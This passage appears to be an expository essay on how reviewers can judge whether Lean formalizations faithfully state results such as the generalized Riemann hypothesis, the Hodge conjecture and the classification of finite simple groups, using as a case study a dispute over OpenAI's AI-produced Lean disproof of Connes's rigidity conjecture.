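L(χ, s) = χ(1) + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …,

extended beyond the region where the sum converges, as with ζ. In ordinary notation, the three statements are these:

| Characters | Hypotheses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
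| All | Re s > 1/2, and either χ is not trivial or s ≠ 1 | L(χ, s) ≠ 0 |
| All | 0 < Re s < 1 and L(χ, s) = 0 | Re s = 1/2 |
| Primitive ones | 0 < Re s < 1 and L(χ, s) = 0 | Re s = 1/2 |

Re s is the real part of s. The trivial character is 1 wherever it isn't 0, and a primitive character is one that doesn't come from a smaller modulus.

The word "either" in the top row matters because L(χ, s) has a pole only when χ is trivial and s = 1, and the condition excludes exactly that combination. If the condition were "χ is not trivial and s ≠ 1", the theorem would leave out every trivial character, including the case N = 1, which gives the zeta function. The theorem would still be true, so proving it would not have revealed the omission.

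The strict inequality 0 < Re s also does real work. Take the trivial character modulo 2, which keeps only the odd terms of the zeta function's sum. Its L-function is

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 2⁻ˢ)·ζ(s).

This is 0 whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at every integer multiple of 2πi/log 2 (about 9.06i), including s = 0. All of these points have real part 0, so the statement for all characters would be false with ≤ in place of <.

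One might expect primitive characters to avoid this problem, but they don't at s = 0. Let χ(n) be 1 when n leaves remainder 1 or 4 on division by 5, −1 when it leaves 2 or 3, and 0 when 5 divides it. This character is primitive. A standard formula gives

L(χ, 0) = −(1 − 2 − 3 + 4)/5 = 0,

so the primitive version needs the strict inequality as well.

The statement for primitive characters follows from the one for all characters, so it is only a convenience. All three statements use Mathlib's definition of the L-function, which leaves a reviewer only a few short conditions to judge, and these appear to be right. A headline might suggest a wider scope, because mathematicians also use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families of functions. Here it covers only Dirichlet L-functions, according to Sutherland's record.

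### Statements with thousands of lines of definitions

The Riemann statement is easy to review because Mathlib already had the zeta function. The Hodge conjecture is harder to review because Mathlib lacked the main ingredients for stating it. The conjecture concerns smooth geometric objects defined by polynomial equations. Roughly, it claims that certain classes attached to such an object, called Hodge classes, all come from smaller objects of the same kind inside it. Stating this requires the cycle class map, which assigns a class to each smaller object. Mathlib had no such map when Buzzard wrote his post, which is one reason the proposed Lean statement needed over 10,000 further lines.

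Mistakes in those lines could make the statement false or trivially true. If the map sent every smaller object to 0, the statement would be false, because nonzero Hodge classes exist. It would be trivially true if the definition of "Hodge class" admitted only 0.

Reviewers can test the Lean definitions against known cases. Solomon Lefschetz proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture a century ago, so that case should be provable from the definitions. It would not be if the map from algebraic cycles to cohomology classes sent everything to 0. But a definition of Hodge class that admitted only 0 would pass this test, so the reviewer needs a second one, such as a proof that a line in the projective plane gives a nonzero Hodge class.

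The same reasoning applies to Buzzard's remark that Axiom's proof is the best evidence for the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. A proof rules out a list that omits a real simple group, but it doesn't rule out a list that includes too much or a definition of "finite simple group" that is too narrow.

For the 26 sporadic groups, this evidence is stronger than it may seem. Suppose that each of the 26 entries in the code defines a single group, and that the infinite families on the list are correct. The real sporadic groups belong to none of those families, so the theorem can be true only if each of them matches one of the 26 entries. Since the 26 groups are all different, every entry must define one of them, though two entries could have each other's names. A reviewer who accepted the assumptions would not have to check the construction of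 the Monster, the largest sporadic group, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

The infinite families have no such check, because there is no count to compare. In the worst case, a faulty definition of "group of Lie type", which covers most of the families, might admit every finite simple group, making the theorem trivial. A separate proof that every group on the list is simple would expose some overly broad definitions, but it would not expose this one.

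So Buzzard's remark holds up well for the part of the statement that looks most intimidating. A reviewer with limited time should instead start by checking the definition of a simple group, the families, and whether each sporadic entry describes only one group.

### What a charge of misformalization has to exhibit

A counterexample reverses these risks. It proves that some object has a list of properties, so the danger is that the code defines one of those properties too broadly. This was the issue in a dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture. OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 that its AI had disproved the conjecture, with about 37,000 lines of Lean.

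The conjecture is about L(G), an algebra of operators built from a group G. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, both groups with four elements give ℂ⁴, four independent copies of the complex numbers. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens for a countably infinite group with two properties. The first is ICC, meaning that every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), a rigidity condition on how the group can act on spaces of vectors.

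J. L. Nielsen soon objected that OpenAI's disproof was invalid. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the abstract, in which Nielsen describes two independent failures and concludes that the conjecture is still open. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*, Nielsen argues that one of the groups is neither ICC nor has property (T), and there are three possible explanations for how the code could still pass:

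- The Lean definition of property (T) differs from Kazhdan's.
- The proof covers part of a group, and the code credits the result to the whole.
- The group in the code isn't the one in OpenAI's written description.

Only a faulty definition would undermine the disproof. If the theorem's statement is about the whole group, the kernel won't accept a proof that covers only part of it. If the written description doesn't match the code, the description is wrong, but the conjecture is still false, because any pair of groups with the required properties refutes it.

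To show that a definition is faulty, a critic has to produce something that satisfies the Lean version and not the ordinary one. For ICC, one element would be enough. Nielsen's objection refers to a group with central elements, which commute with everything. Such an element is its own only conjugate, so a group with one other than the identity can't be ICC. But the element has to belong to the group in the Lean theorem. By 梦晨's account, Nielsen thought that whether the code's ICC lemmas cover every element of that group depends on how two parts of the construction connect, but the kernel checks that kind of connection.

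Nielsen also formalized both objections in Lean, and the code compiles, but this supports them less than it seems to. If Nielsen's theorems and OpenAI's were about the same group and used the same definitions, together they would prove a contradiction, and the fault would be in Lean itself. Otherwise, the two sets of code differ in a group or a definition, and the critic has to identify the difference and show that OpenAI's version is the wrong one. Compiling the objection can't show this, just as compiling the original proof couldn't show that its statement was faithful.

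Work published since then supports OpenAI's claim. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T) and explains why they aren't isomorphic. Each combines a commutative group with a second group that has no elements of finite order except the identity. In one, every element of the commutative part squares to the identity, while the other has elements of order four. Weisstein's reference entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, also treats the conjecture as disproved.

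More importantly, the case against the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's code. Zhou independently constructed a different pair of groups, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Another note, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives a third construction in which readers can check the ICC property by hand.

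That note also shows how to settle a suspicion about central elements. Its simpler group consists of pairs (v, g), where v is a list of four integers and g is a matrix from a certain group of 4 × 4 integer matrices. The matrix −I, which reverses the sign of every vector, commutes with all the others, so it looks like a threat to ICC. But conjugating (v, −I) by the pair (m, I) gives

(v + 2m, −I),

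which is different for every m. The element therefore has infinitely many conjugates, even though −I is central among the matrices.

Nielsen made a similar charge against the Riemann proof, writing on 23 November, two days after the certification, that the code "does not prove Riemann" (quoted in Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*). This contradicts the Lean and Mathlib communities, and the statement is short enough to list what would have to be wrong for the charge to hold. Mathlib's ζ could have the wrong value at some number other than 1, but the two theorems that determine ζ rule that out. The clauses could wrongly exclude a possible zero off the line, but they exclude only 1 and the negative even numbers. The remaining possibilities are a mismatch that both comparison tools missed or an invalid step that every checker accepted.
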